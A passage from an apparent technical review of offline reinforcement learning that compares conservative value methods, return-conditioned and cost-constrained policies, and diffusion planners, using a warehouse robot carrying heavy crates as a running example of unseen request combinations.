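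The study's remedy, an algorithm called PARS, multiplies all rewards by a large constant, uses layer normalisation, and trains the network to give very low values to actions 100 to 1,000 times beyond the physical limits. The value estimates then tend to slope downwards outside the data. On eight datasets in which a four-legged robot must navigate mazes, PARS averaged 81.6 points, and the best of ten earlier methods averaged 60.6. It did this without specifically penalising unseen actions inside the hull, which suggests that the worst errors on these tasks lay outside it.

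*When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) found that errors in learned values tend to be low in or near the convex hull of the data, which is mildly encouraging for interpolation. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, use the same idea to correct the estimate for an unseen action by moving it towards the estimate for a nearby recorded action. But one of their two safety guarantees only limits how far a learned value can differ from the learned value at the nearest recording, and the other only ensures that learned values vary continuously. The estimates are close to the truth only if the true values vary smoothly too. True values can instead change abruptly, as when a robot that needs 8 m to stop brakes 7.9 m from a shelf rather than 8.1 m and hits it.

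Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) give a real example in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, where they mapped the values that a standard network had learned for reaching a goal in a maze. States just across a wall from the goal had high values, although the robot would need a long detour to reach it. Such states can lie deep inside the hull. Networks that compute the value as a kind of distance between learned descriptions of state and goal showed much less of this error. This supports the suggestion from the bilinear models that the network's structure matters at least as much as the training objective.

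The studies above draw the hull around actions or state-action pairs, but one can also draw it around requests. If slow and light are each coded as 0, and fast and heavy as 1, the recorded combinations of speed and load are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and their hull is the triangle with those corners. "Fast, heavy" is (1,1), which is outside the triangle. The additive rule could reach it only by giving (0,0) a weight of −1, and a convex hull does not allow negative weights. The closest interpolation can get is (0.5,0.5), a speed halfway between slow and fast with a load halfway between light and heavy.

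Yao and colleagues also count a neighbourhood around the hull as safe. One radius they use is the largest distance from any point in the hull to the nearest recording. In the warehouse, this would be about 0.71. The most dangerous order, (1,1), is exactly that far from the triangle, so it would just qualify as safe, and the label therefore means little without knowledge of the brakes.

### Three ways to be conservative

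Conservatism in this field means keeping the policy away from actions the data do not cover, or lowering those actions' estimated value. The oldest of the main approaches restricts which actions the policy may choose. In batch-constrained Q-learning, Fujimoto and colleagues train a generator to propose actions like those recorded in similar states. A second network can adjust each proposal slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method is close to plain imitation with a single proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the proposals become more numerous and the adjustments larger.

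The method matched or beat the policy that produced the data in all their tests, and its value estimates stayed stable. It also clearly outperformed a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time. Plain imitation did better only on clean expert data. They prove that Q-learning restricted to recorded actions does at least as well as the policy that produced the data from any recorded state, provided that values are stored in a table and the environment has no randomness. The theorem does not cover states outside the data, where there are no recorded actions to choose from.

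Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the estimates instead. It adds a penalty to the usual training error:

α · E_{s∼D} [ log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) − E_{a∼β(·|s)} Q(s,a) ]

Here D is the dataset, β is the behaviour policy and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term inside the brackets is a smooth version of the highest estimate among all actions, and the second is the average estimate for the recorded actions. To reduce the difference, training has to lower high estimates that the data don't support. In the shelf example, suppose operators braked hard as often as they braked gently. Per unit of α, the penalty pushes down the 0.9 estimate for swerving with a force of 0.39, and pushes up the 0.7 and 0.6 estimates for braking with forces of 0.18 and 0.21. The push continues until the ordinary training error balances it. For an agent that takes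 requests, Q(s,a,g) replaces Q(s,a) and the average also runs over the requests in training.

Implicit Q-learning, by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, never uses the value of an unrecorded action during training. It learns a second function V(s), which estimates how good the better recorded actions in a state are, and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q(s,a). To fit V, it weights squared errors unevenly. With the weight τ at 0.9, the error for a recorded value above V counts nine times as much as the error for one equally far below. If the recorded values are 0.7 and 0.6, V settles at 0.69, close to the best recorded value, because that is where 0.9 × (0.7 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 0.6). The value estimate of 0.9 for swerving does not affect V.

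The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(α(Q − V)) so that better actions count for more. This is safe but can miss the best action. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* points out that if the best action lies between two clusters of recorded ones, a policy trained this way and flexible enough to fit the clusters closely will almost never choose it.

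### What remains open at a new request

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the main bottleneck for current offline methods is generalising to new states. The remedies above deal mostly with a different problem, which is what to do about untried actions in familiar states. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, define a pessimistic value function as one that never exceeds the true value for any action, but they require this only at states in the dataset. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) gives the general objective for agents that take goals:

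J_D(π) − α · E_{(s,g,a)∼D} [C(π(s,g), a)]

J_D(π) is the return of policy π estimated from the data, and C measures how far the policy's choice departs from the recorded action. The average covers only states and goals in the dataset, so a request absent from the dataset adds nothing to it.

Suppose we add 100 to any trained value function's estimate for driving at full speed when the request is "fast, heavy", a combination absent from the training data, and change nothing else. Because the request stays the same throughout a run, updates for other requests never use the altered estimates. The training error and the penalties therefore stay the same, so they cannot rule out this change, even though it makes the agent drive off at full speed with the heavy crate. Duan and colleagues likewise call value predictions highly unreliable in states with unseen combinations.

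A real network would probably not make such a jump, but it could lose the penalty in a subtler way. Suppose conservatism lowers the value of an unrecorded action by 0.3. Full speed is unrecorded for "slow, light" and "slow, heavy", so its value drops by 0.3 in both cases. It is recorded for "fast, light", so its value there does not change. If the network extends these adjustments additively, the adjustment for "fast, heavy" is 0 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0, and full speed with the heavy crate carries no penalty even though it was never recorded. Doubling the penalty would not help, because the two terms would still cancel.

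Weltevrede and colleagues show in another setting that the pattern of pessimism can matter more than its amount. They trained networks to control a simulated two-joint arm with its shoulder at one of four places on a circle, then tested it at other places. Moving the shoulder only rotates the task, so a good agent should ignore its position. When the pessimistic values were the same at all four places, the test return was 0.99 (about 1 is best), even with values up to 10 below the truth. When the pessimism varied between places in a misleading way, the test return was 0.73 at a pessimism of 0.1 and 0.23 at 10. Training performance also fell at 10, so poor generalisation does not explain all of that drop.

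They also tested full offline learning with recordings from a single shoulder position. After training on expert data, implicit Q-learning scored 0.49 in the tests. Adding a term that penalised the policy for changing its output under 90-degree rotations raised the score to 0.98. On poor data, the same change raised it from 0.32 to 0.85. However, the developers have to know the symmetry in advance, and no such symmetry links light and heavy crates.

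How well a constraint protects the robot also depends on the constraint's inputs. The generator in batch-constrained Q-learning receives only the state. Once the robot has lifted the heavy crate, its state is familiar from many slow runs, so the generator should propose gentle driving whatever the request was. The value network can't reliably rank these proposals, but operators have at least done all of them with a heavy crate. A generator that also received the request would have no examples for "fast, heavy" and could propose anything. Even the state-only generator stops offering protection if the robot gets up to speed, since fast movement with a heavy crate is itself a new state. Levine and colleagues warn that an agent in unfamiliar states may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run. For plain imitation, this makes the worst-case error grow with the square of the run's length.

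Some recent methods extend training or caution to pairings that the data lack. Many agents train on a state from one recording and a goal from another. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) explains that this can make them overestimate the value of goals that cannot be reached from the state. It describes a method called CGCIVL, which penalises high values for such pairs. CGCIVL helps on stitching tasks but depends on identifying the unreachable pairs correctly. Lawson and colleagues also used their generated goals to train a value function, which raised average performance on image-based tasks from 4 to 36. Both methods rely on goals that occur somewhere in the recordings, and "fast, heavy" does not occur in any of them.

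*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy on imagined runs of tasks outside the data. It weights each imagined step by 1/(1 + λu), where u measures how much several learned models disagree and λ sets the strength of the pessimism. If λu is 3, the step gets a quarter of full weight. This uncertainty penalty only works if the models disagree where they are wrong. By default, the value function learns only from real steps, so the values that guide the policy on the imagined tasks are extrapolated.

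### GOAT and the case against pessimism

The best-known evidence that pessimism makes it harder to reach new goals comes from *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023). In the first experiment, an agent moved a point on a plane. The training data mostly covered the upper half of a circle, while the test goals lay all around that circle and around another twice as large. The ideal policy is to head straight for the goal, and imitation of clean expert data learned this well enough to reach new goals. Conservative Q-learning, trained on the same data, kept to the upper half. It generalised fairly well only when the dataset was large and varied. Imitation did badly on noisy data because it copied the noise.

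Weighted imitation did well on both kinds of data. It copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected, much as implicit Q-learning does in its last step. GOAT, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, maximises the average of w · log π(a|s,g), where the weight is

w = u(s,g) · exp(βA(s,a,g)) · 1[A(s,a,g) ≥ c]

The advantage A estimates how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour. The last factor is 1 if the advantage is at least c and 0 otherwise, so it discards the worst examples. The factor u is larger where several value networks disagree, which gives more weight to rare pairs of state and goal.

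They tested the methods on 26 tasks with a simulated robot arm or hand. Nine tasks used the same kinds of goals as the training data. The other 17 used goals (and sometimes starting positions) from elsewhere, such as the left side of a table when the recordings covered only the right. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Method | 9 familiar tasks | 17 tasks with new goals | Drop |
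|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT, with cautious value estimates | 91.2 | 70.9 | 20.3 |
| WGCSL, an earlier weighted imitation method | 88.1 | 62.1 | 26.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 68.7 | 46.5 | 22.2 |
| GoFAR, another weighted imitation method | 83.3 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| DDPG, without pessimism | 44.6 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Plain imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that pessimism may have held conservative Q-learning back, but the figures only partly support this. Conservative Q-learning was also almost 20 points behind WGCSL on familiar goals, mostly because it never learned to slide objects or control the hand properly. Without those tasks, it averages 92% on familiar goals and 64% on new ones, a drop of 28 points, while WGCSL drops 23 points, from 97% to 74%. This suggests that pessimism reduces performance on new goals, but by much less than the headline gap of 16 points.

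In the comparison with DDPG, by contrast, pessimism roughly doubled success on new goals. GOAT is also somewhat conservative, since it learns only from recorded actions and its best version deliberately leans towards low value estimates. Plain imitation with relabelled goals succeeded on 28.8% of the tasks with new goals, and adding the exponential weight alone raised that by 24.3 points. Value estimates therefore matter a great deal in GOAT, but it uses them to choose among recorded actions and never searches for the highest value.

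Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy can fall short of an expert on new goals. The bound is 2R/(1 − γ)² times a sum of four terms, where R is the largest reward for one step. The terms are the error in imitating a stand-in for the expert, the gap between the stand-in and the true expert, the difference between the training and test distributions, and a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The first two explain why GOAT weights its examples by advantage. For an unseen request, the problem is the third term, which reaches its maximum of 2 when the two distributions do not overlap. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then at least 40,000 R, but no return can exceed 100 R, so the theorem allows any result. A second theorem supports giving all pairs of state and goal equal weight in training, but weighting cannot make up for a pair that is missing from the data.

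The new goals in these tests are also mostly unseen values rather than unseen combinations.

### Tests on new combinations and new tasks

*Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2023) addresses the question of unseen combinations much more directly. Each of its 256 simulated tasks combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle and an objective, with four options for each. The agent receives a code for each part. It trained on 224 combinations and was tested on the other 32.

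With expert data, from agents that succeeded about 90% of the time, plain imitation succeeded on 73% of attempts at unseen combinations and implicit Q-learning on 68%. With data from agents that succeeded about 30% of the time, imitation succeeded on 21% and implicit Q-learning on 24%. With data recorded during training, from the first attempts up to that 30% level, imitation scored 0% and implicit Q-learning 9%. Which method generalises better seems to depend on the quality of the data. Conservative Q-learning scored 0% throughout, even on its training tasks with expert data, so the experiment provides no information on how it generalises.

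On the expert data, the structure of the network mattered more than the choice between these two methods. When Hussing and colleagues used networks with a separate module for each robot, object, obstacle and objective, success on unseen combinations rose to 88% for imitation and 86% for implicit Q-learning. However, the split was fairly generous. The agents had 224 combinations, so every missing task had many close neighbours, and an additive rule for four attributes with four values each needs only 13 well-chosen combinations.

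In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) found that methods that learn values generalised better than imitation overall, especially on data of mixed quality. They trained teams of agents on tasks such as collecting shelves in a simulated warehouse, then tested them on tasks with different layouts and numbers of agents. By contrast, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) had found that popular offline methods did not outperform imitation in new environments.

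In one of the four environments, conservative Q-learning got worse as the number of training tasks grew. Hidaoui and colleagues suspect that the data there contained too many expert runs and too few poor ones. A greater variety of training tasks helped most in their experiments, raising performance on unseen tasks 3.2-fold on average. More recordings of the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but hardly helped on new ones.

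Agents that receive a new reward function after training provide further evidence for conservatism. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) found that such agents overestimate the value of unseen actions when trained on poor data. Conservative versions did better overall and no worse on large, diverse datasets. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same result. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes a separate weakness in imitation, which struggles with stitching.

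### When failing is the safer result

Success rates like those in Yang and colleagues' benchmark count harmless and harmful failures alike, so they leave out part of the case for conservatism. If a warehouse robot asked for a fast, heavy delivery drives slowly, the customer waits, but if it drives fast because its value function overestimates the result, it may hit someone. When mistakes can do that much harm, a method that reaches fewer new goals can still be the better choice.

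But this argument holds only if the conservative agent fails harmlessly, and familiar actions are not always harmless. Braking 4 m before a shelf is familiar and sensible for a fast robot with a light crate. With the heavy crate it leads to a collision, because the robot needs 8 m to stop. A policy that sets off fast, as it learned to from the "fast, light" data, and then brakes at the usual 4 m would take only familiar actions and still hit the shelf. In Duan and colleagues' driving tests, agents trained with conservative Q-learning still crashed in unfamiliar mixes of traffic.

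Low value estimates alone do not make a robot stop. If training lowers the values of all actions by the same amount, their order stays the same and the robot chooses the same action as before. For low estimates to make the robot cautious, developers have to include an action such as waiting or calling an operator, and give it a value that does not depend on the network's estimate for the heavy crate. They also have to make sure that the estimate for setting off is low when it should be, which the recordings cannot guarantee for "fast, heavy".

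## Policies conditioned on target returns, cost limits and preferences

Wrong value estimates do harm because the agent searches for the action with the highest estimate. Return conditioning uses neither the estimates nor the search. For each moment in a recording, developers add up the rewards from that moment to the end of the run and train a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and this sum. To use the policy, they enter a high number as its target. After each step they subtract the reward just received, so a policy that started with a target of 90 and has collected 30 continues with a target of 60. The Decision Transformer, the best-known method of this kind, uses the same type of network as language models and also takes the most recent states and actions as input.

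The policy learns which actions came before high returns in its training data, and these may differ from the actions that usually lead to high returns.

### Why a high target can select luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the difference with small gambles, and a version of this example works for the warehouse. The robot can reach the packing station by the main aisle or by a shortcut. The main aisle always earns 0.9 points. The shortcut is clear one time in ten, when it earns 1 point, and otherwise it earns nothing. The operators used each route half the time. If the developers ask for a return of 1, the policy imitates the runs that earned 1, all of which used the shortcut, so it takes the shortcut every time and averages 0.1 points. With a target of 0.9, it would take the main aisle every time and average 0.9.

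In other cases, no target produces the best behaviour. Suppose that one route succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, that success earns 1 point and failure 0, and that the operators took the better route in only 10 of 100 runs. Each route then produced about nine successes. A policy that imitates the successes takes each route half the time and averages 0.5 points, although always taking the better route would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and targeting that would give worse results. An ordinary value estimate, which averages the outcomes of each action, would find the better route in both examples.

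### Three conditions for return conditioning

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy comes close to its target under three conditions. The environment has to be nearly deterministic, so that the same action in the same state almost always has the same result. The developers have to know a suitable target. And the target has to lie within the returns that the data contain. If the developers also count the target down as described above, the policy's average return falls short of the target by at most

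ε(1/α + 2)H²

where H is the number of steps in a run, ε is the chance that a step has an unusual result, and α is the share of recorded runs that achieved the target. Each step earns between 0 and 1 points. For a run of ten steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a surprise at each step, and a target that 10% of the recorded runs achieved, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points. If only 1% of the runs achieved it, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which is more than the run could earn in total. For a target that no run achieved, α is zero and the theorem promises nothing, just as the formula for the policy itself becomes 0/0.

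In a fully deterministic environment, the policy is optimal if the target equals the best achievable return, but developers rarely know that number. They often use the highest return in the dataset instead, which may have come from a lucky run if the environment is random.

The third condition can fail even when the data contain every step of a good solution. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a point moving at random across a plane with a goal region in the middle. In one version, the point earned 1 for each step in the goal region and lost 1 for each step in a ring around it. A walk that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than it gained, so the data contained few positive returns, if any, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward instead faded gradually with distance from the goal, the same policies did well, though not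 as well as implicit Q-learning. In another of their examples, which has no randomness after the start, a target high enough to make the policy choose the right first action occurs in at most one in 10^(H/2) recorded runs, where H is the number of steps, or one in ten billion for 20-step runs.

Methods that learn values did better than return conditioning on most of the D4RL datasets tested. Return conditioning did relatively well on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand handling a pen, where one of the value-based methods was highly unstable.

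### What the newer theory adds

Setting the target return once at the start and then subtracting points as they are earned also prevents the policy from stitching together parts of different recorded runs. Suppose one recorded run earned 5 points on the way to the charging station and 4 afterwards, while another earned 2 and then 6. With a target of 9, the policy follows the first run to the station, where its remaining target is 4, so it finishes as the first run did. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reset the target at every step to the highest return that any recorded run earned from the current state onwards. At the station this is 6, so the policy switches to the second run and earns 11 points in total.

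They prove that, in a deterministic environment, this does at least as well as any counted-down target. It can still miss the best combination. If the first run had earned only 1 point after the station, its total of 6 would be lower than the second run's 8, so the policy would start like the second run and end with 8 points instead of the possible 11. They also prove that an extension looking several steps ahead can find the best behaviour within the data.

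Resetting the target keeps it within the returns recorded from the current state, which prevents one kind of unsupported request. But the highest of those returns may still have come from luck. In the shortcut example, the highest recorded return is 1, so the policy would still take the shortcut every time.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, shows that if a policy learns exactly what the operators did in successful runs, its success rate is never lower than theirs. In a one-step task, the relative improvement equals the action-influence. This is the variance of the success rates across the operators' actions, divided by the square of their average success rate. For the two routes with success rates of 90% and 10%, the operators' average is 0.18 and the variance is 0.0576, so the action-influence is 0.0576/0.18² = 1.78. The success rate rises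 by 178%, from 0.18 to 0.5, as in the count above.

The same number also measures how far the new policy moves from the operators' behaviour, using the χ² divergence, which heavily penalises shifts towards rare actions. Developers can therefore estimate the improvement by comparing the two policies, without new trials. If two routes succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the operators use them equally, imitating the successful attempts raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. This is 1% of the possible gain, because the method hardly changes the policy.

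The guarantee holds only if the criterion for success matches the objective. When returns are between 0 and 1, developers can ensure this by counting each recorded run as a success with a probability equal to its return. In the example of the main aisle and the shortcut, the resulting policy takes the main aisle 90% of the time and averages 0.82 points. The operators who made the recordings averaged 0.5, and the policy trained on the same recordings but given a target of 1 averaged 0.1.

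A return threshold is a riskier criterion. The paper gives an example with 100 actions, where 99 average a reward of 0.5 but often give extreme rewards, and one reliably earns about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds lead to the reliable action and do better than the matching criterion. Very high thresholds lead to the volatile actions, and the average reward falls below that of choosing at random.

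### Which number the agent sacrifices

A dataset always has a highest return, but there may be no single best combination of return and cost. Suppose cost counts near misses with people, and some recorded runs had a return of 100 and a cost of 10, while others had a return of 60 and a cost of 2. A manager asks for a return of 100 and a cost of 2. Each number appears in the data, but no run had both. The request may even be impossible to meet, if the higher return came from driving faster and the speed caused the near misses.

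Suppose the robot drove at 10 km/h in the first kind of run and at 6 km/h in the second. A policy that sets the speed in km/h to a tenth of the target return fits these recordings exactly, and so does one that sets it to 5 plus half the target cost. Given the manager's request, the first policy drives at 10 km/h and will probably cause about ten near misses, while the second drives at 6 km/h and falls 40 points short of the target return. The average of the two policies also fits the recordings, but it drives at 8 km/h and may miss both targets. Because all three policies fit equally well, training on these runs gives no reason to prefer any of them.

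Such conflicts can also arise partway through a run that started with a reasonable request. If the robot starts with a return target of 100 and a cost limit of 10, then earns 20 points and has nine near misses in the first few minutes, it continues with a return target of 80 and a cost limit of 1. The recordings may contain nothing like that combination.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

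Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to resolve such conflicts in favour of the cost target. The policy receives a target return and a target cost, and both count down during the run. Before training, they generate pairs of targets in which the return is higher than any recorded at that cost. For each pair, they copy the run with the highest return among those that stayed within the cost target, and label the copy with the conflicting pair. In the example, they would copy a run with a return of 60 and a cost of 2, but label it "return 100, cost 2". The policy then learns to drive at 6 km/h when it gets that request, which meets the cost target but falls short of the target return.

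A lucky run with a high return and a low cost could spoil this procedure, because the procedure would copy it for many conflicting requests. The researchers therefore filter out outliers and copy from several runs near the best safe one.

The paper calls the conflicting pairs infeasible, but the recordings alone cannot show that they are. Even if a skilled operator could earn 100 points with two near misses, the relabelled copies would train the policy not to attempt it, which is a sensible default for a safety limit.

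The tests of the policy used five simulated tasks in which cars, drones and four-legged robots earn points for moving fast or circling and incur costs for leaving a safe area or, in some tasks, speeding. In the table, return is scaled so that 100 is the best recorded run, and cost is a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Policy | Average return | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
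|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| The same without relabelled copies | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost target added | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| Imitation of recorded runs within the limit | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |

Without the relabelled copies, the policy exceeded the cost limit, and its return was only two points higher. When the researchers kept the cost target fixed and raised the return target, this version's cost rose until it exceeded the limit. The full version's return levelled off, and its cost stayed within the limit.

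They also fixed the return target and varied the cost limit without retraining. The actual cost rose and fell with the limit and stayed below it. When the limit exceeded the highest cost in the data, both return and cost levelled off, while a simpler policy that imitated actions given the state and cost limit either incurred much higher costs or lost much of its return. This is encouraging for unseen cost limits, but the data suited the test unusually well because the researchers had collected runs across a wide range of costs and thinned them so that no part of the range dominated.

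The conflict between high return and the cost limit also depends on the training data. On two of the tasks, the researchers removed the runs that broke the limit and earned more than the best safe ones. The average cost of an ordinary Decision Transformer with no cost target then fell from 3.58 times the limit to 0.97 times, with almost the same return. Once the most rewarding runs are also safe, a high return target no longer steers the policy towards unsafe behaviour.

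Later studies found the Constrained Decision Transformer less reliable. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that its actual cost could exceed the target cost, stay far below it, or do both at different settings of the same task. In another comparison, with a limit of 10, it stayed within the limit on only 16 of 38 tasks. It exceeded the limit on three of the five tasks from the original study, which had also used a limit of 10. Different datasets and training may explain some of the difference in results.

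### Separating the limit from the preference

That comparison comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method avoids the conflict between targets by not asking for a particular return. It is a diffusion planner, which generates a whole stretch of behaviour at once by removing noise, and it aims to draw trajectories τ with probability

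p*(τ|l) ∝ p_β(τ) · 1[C(τ) ≤ l] · exp(λR(τ))

The first factor is how likely the trajectory is in the recordings. The second is 1 if its cost C is within the limit l and 0 otherwise. The third gives more weight to a higher return R, and λ sets the strength of that preference. In the example, a limit of 2 leaves only the runs with a return of 60, however large λ is. A limit of 10 allows both kinds of run, and the third factor favours those with a return of 100. The manager sets only the limit, and so can no longer request a return of 100 at a cost of 2.

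The trained planner only approximates this formula. The network that removes the noise takes the cost limit as an input, while the gradient of a separate reward predictor pushes the trajectory towards a higher return. High returns and high costs often occur together, so this push can also raise the cost. Chen and colleagues therefore train the reward predictor to rank any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps below every trajectory that does not. The robot carries out only those first steps before it plans again, so it can still avoid later costs. Their theorem gives conditions under which this ranking reduces the extra cost, but it does not guarantee that the cost stays within the limit.

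The planner stayed within the cost limit on 36 of the 38 tasks, against 27 for the next best method. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that a gradient controlled the cost and the reward became the input, the planner broke the limit on all five tasks they tried. On four tasks with limits of 10, 20 and 30, a single trained planner kept its cost below each limit and earned more reward as the limit rose. It also adapted when the limit changed from 1 to 3 to 10 within a run.

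The two failures were large. On one circling task with a simulated drone, the planner did poorly on both measures, with a cost 4.56 times the limit and a slightly negative return on the benchmark's scale. On the other, its cost was 2.74 times the limit. The scores are averages over 20 runs with each of three random seeds, so a task that counts as safe may still include individual runs that broke the limit.

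### Preferences missing from the data

Users may prefer to state how much each objective matters, for example 70% for speed and 30% for saving energy. The best outcomes for all such preferences form the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. If the training data cover only some preferences, the front a policy learns may have gaps or leave out the extremes.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MODULI*, train a diffusion planner that takes both a preference and a target for each objective. Asking for the highest recorded value of every objective at once creates the same conflict as asking for a return of 100 at a cost of 2. They therefore measure each run against others with nearly the same preference, so the top target means the best recorded result for roughly that preference.

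The choice of targets made a large difference to the hypervolume, which is the area (or volume) of outcomes that the policy's results match or beat on every objective. On expert data for a simulated two-legged walker, the hypervolume was 5.20 with the new targets and 2.70 when the policy was asked for the highest value of every objective at once. These conflicting targets roughly halved the hypervolume even though the data covered the whole range of preferences.

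When a user requests a missing preference, the planner tends to generate the behaviour for the nearest covered one. To go further, Yuan and colleagues add what they call sliding guidance. They train a second network, the slider, to predict how the planner's output changes as the preference changes. For a preference ω and a small step Δω, the slider learns the slope

[ε(x, ω + Δω) − ε(x, ω − Δω)] / (2Δω)

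where x is the noisy trajectory and ε is the noise that the planner predicts in it. Suppose the data cover weights for speed between 0.15 and 0.85, and a user asks for 0.95. At each denoising step, the planner computes its output for 0.85 and adds 0.10 times the slope. This extends the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, so it works only as long as the right behaviour keeps changing in roughly the same way.

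They tested this by removing 30% of the recorded runs. In one version they cut three gaps inside the range of preferences, and in the other they cut 15% from each end. The table shows their error on the missing preferences for expert data, measured as the average squared distance between the returns achieved and an estimate of the best achievable ones, so lower is better. The figures are in thousands, except for the swimmer's, which are in hundreds. Each comparison is with the better of two earlier return-conditioned methods.

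| Simulated robot | Gaps inside: MODULI | Gaps inside: best earlier | Ends removed: MODULI | Ends removed: best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Hopper | 0.22 | 1.10 | 2.42 | 1.37 |
| Swimmer | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.07 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1.28 | 1.60 | 2.38 | 2.24 |

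MODULI had the lowest error on all six robots when the gaps were inside the range, but on only four when the ends were missing. Its error was larger with the ends missing on every robot, and 11 times as large for the hopper with two objectives. Little of this increase shows up in the hypervolume, which was less than 6% lower on every robot without the ends than with the complete data. In a separate test on nine datasets without ends, the slider reduced the error and increased the hypervolume in most cases.

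These tests concern unseen values rather than unseen combinations. Yuan and colleagues sorted the runs by the weight of the first objective and removed sections of the sorted list. With two objectives, this weight determines the other, so a preference is a single number. The results support interpolation within the range of preferences and, more weakly, a short extrapolation beyond it. They don't show that the planner could handle a familiar preference paired with a load that never appeared with it in training.

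### Testing the targets after training

All of these methods choose their targets from the recordings. Wachi and colleagues instead test different pairs of return and cost targets in the real environment. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL, first trains a Constrained Decision Transformer on the recordings. It then starts with a pair of targets that the developers know to be safe, such as a low return target and a low cost target, and runs the policy a few times to measure its average return and cost.

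A Gaussian process estimates the results of the other settings. This statistical model predicts a smooth function from a few measurements and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The method tries a new setting only if a cautious upper estimate of its cost is within the limit. Once it has explored enough safe settings, it looks for the one with the highest return.

The safety margin in the upper estimate depends on the number of candidate settings, the number of measurements so far and the accepted chance of failure. With 100 settings and a 5% chance of failure, the formula adds about five standard deviations to the predicted cost at the tenth measurement. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with at least the chosen probability (95% here), the average cost stays within the limit at every setting the method tries. They also prove that the method finds nearly the best safe setting after enough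 measurements.

The safety guarantee depends on the initial setting being safe and on the Gaussian process describing well how cost varies with the targets, which requires that cost not change too abruptly from one setting to the next. To justify this description, Wachi and colleagues prove that actual returns and costs differ from their targets by a smooth random function, which shrinks as the dataset grows, plus a small bias. Their proof assumes, among other technical conditions, that the environment is nearly deterministic, that the network can represent the recorded behaviour well, and that the requested pair of return and cost has a positive probability density in the data.

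In the example, a return of 100 at a cost of 2 violates this last assumption, so the proof doesn't cover how the policy responds to it. Testing that setting in the real environment can still show what it does, but only if there is good reason to expect the test to be safe. Trust then comes from those tests rather than from the recordings.

On nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 20, the method was the only one of seven to stay within the limit on every task. The Constrained Decision Transformer with its usual targets exceeded the limit on two. On one of these, a circling task with a four-legged robot, adjusting the targets reduced the cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the limit, while the return fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best recorded run. On a hopping task where the usual targets were too cautious, adjusting them raised the return from 0.68 to 0.83, with a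 cost of 0.42 times the limit. Since the two methods train their policies in the same way, much of the unreliability on these tasks seems to come from poor targets rather than a lack of skill.

Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe trials may occur despite the guarantee, because the model of the costs is not always accurate. The guarantee also covers only the average cost at each setting, so single runs can exceed the limit. That may be acceptable if the result is a brief near miss, but not if a heavy crate could hit someone on the first fast trial.

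## How diffusion planners combine conditions and where errors arise

Most of the agents described so far choose one action at a time. A diffusion planner instead generates a stretch of future behaviour, carries out the first part and plans again. Developers can compute what "fast" and "heavy" would each contribute to a plan and add the two contributions, which gives the planner a way to respond to a combination absent from its training data.

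### From noise to the first action

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced an early planner of this kind in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. It treats a trajectory as a table of numbers, with one column per time step for the robot's state and action. To train it, developers take a recorded trajectory τ and mix it with random noise:

x = √α · τ + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is a table of the same size filled with standard Gaussian noise. The setting α ranges from almost 1, which leaves the recording nearly intact, to almost 0, which leaves nearly pure noise. A network receives the noisy table x and the noise level, and learns to predict ε.

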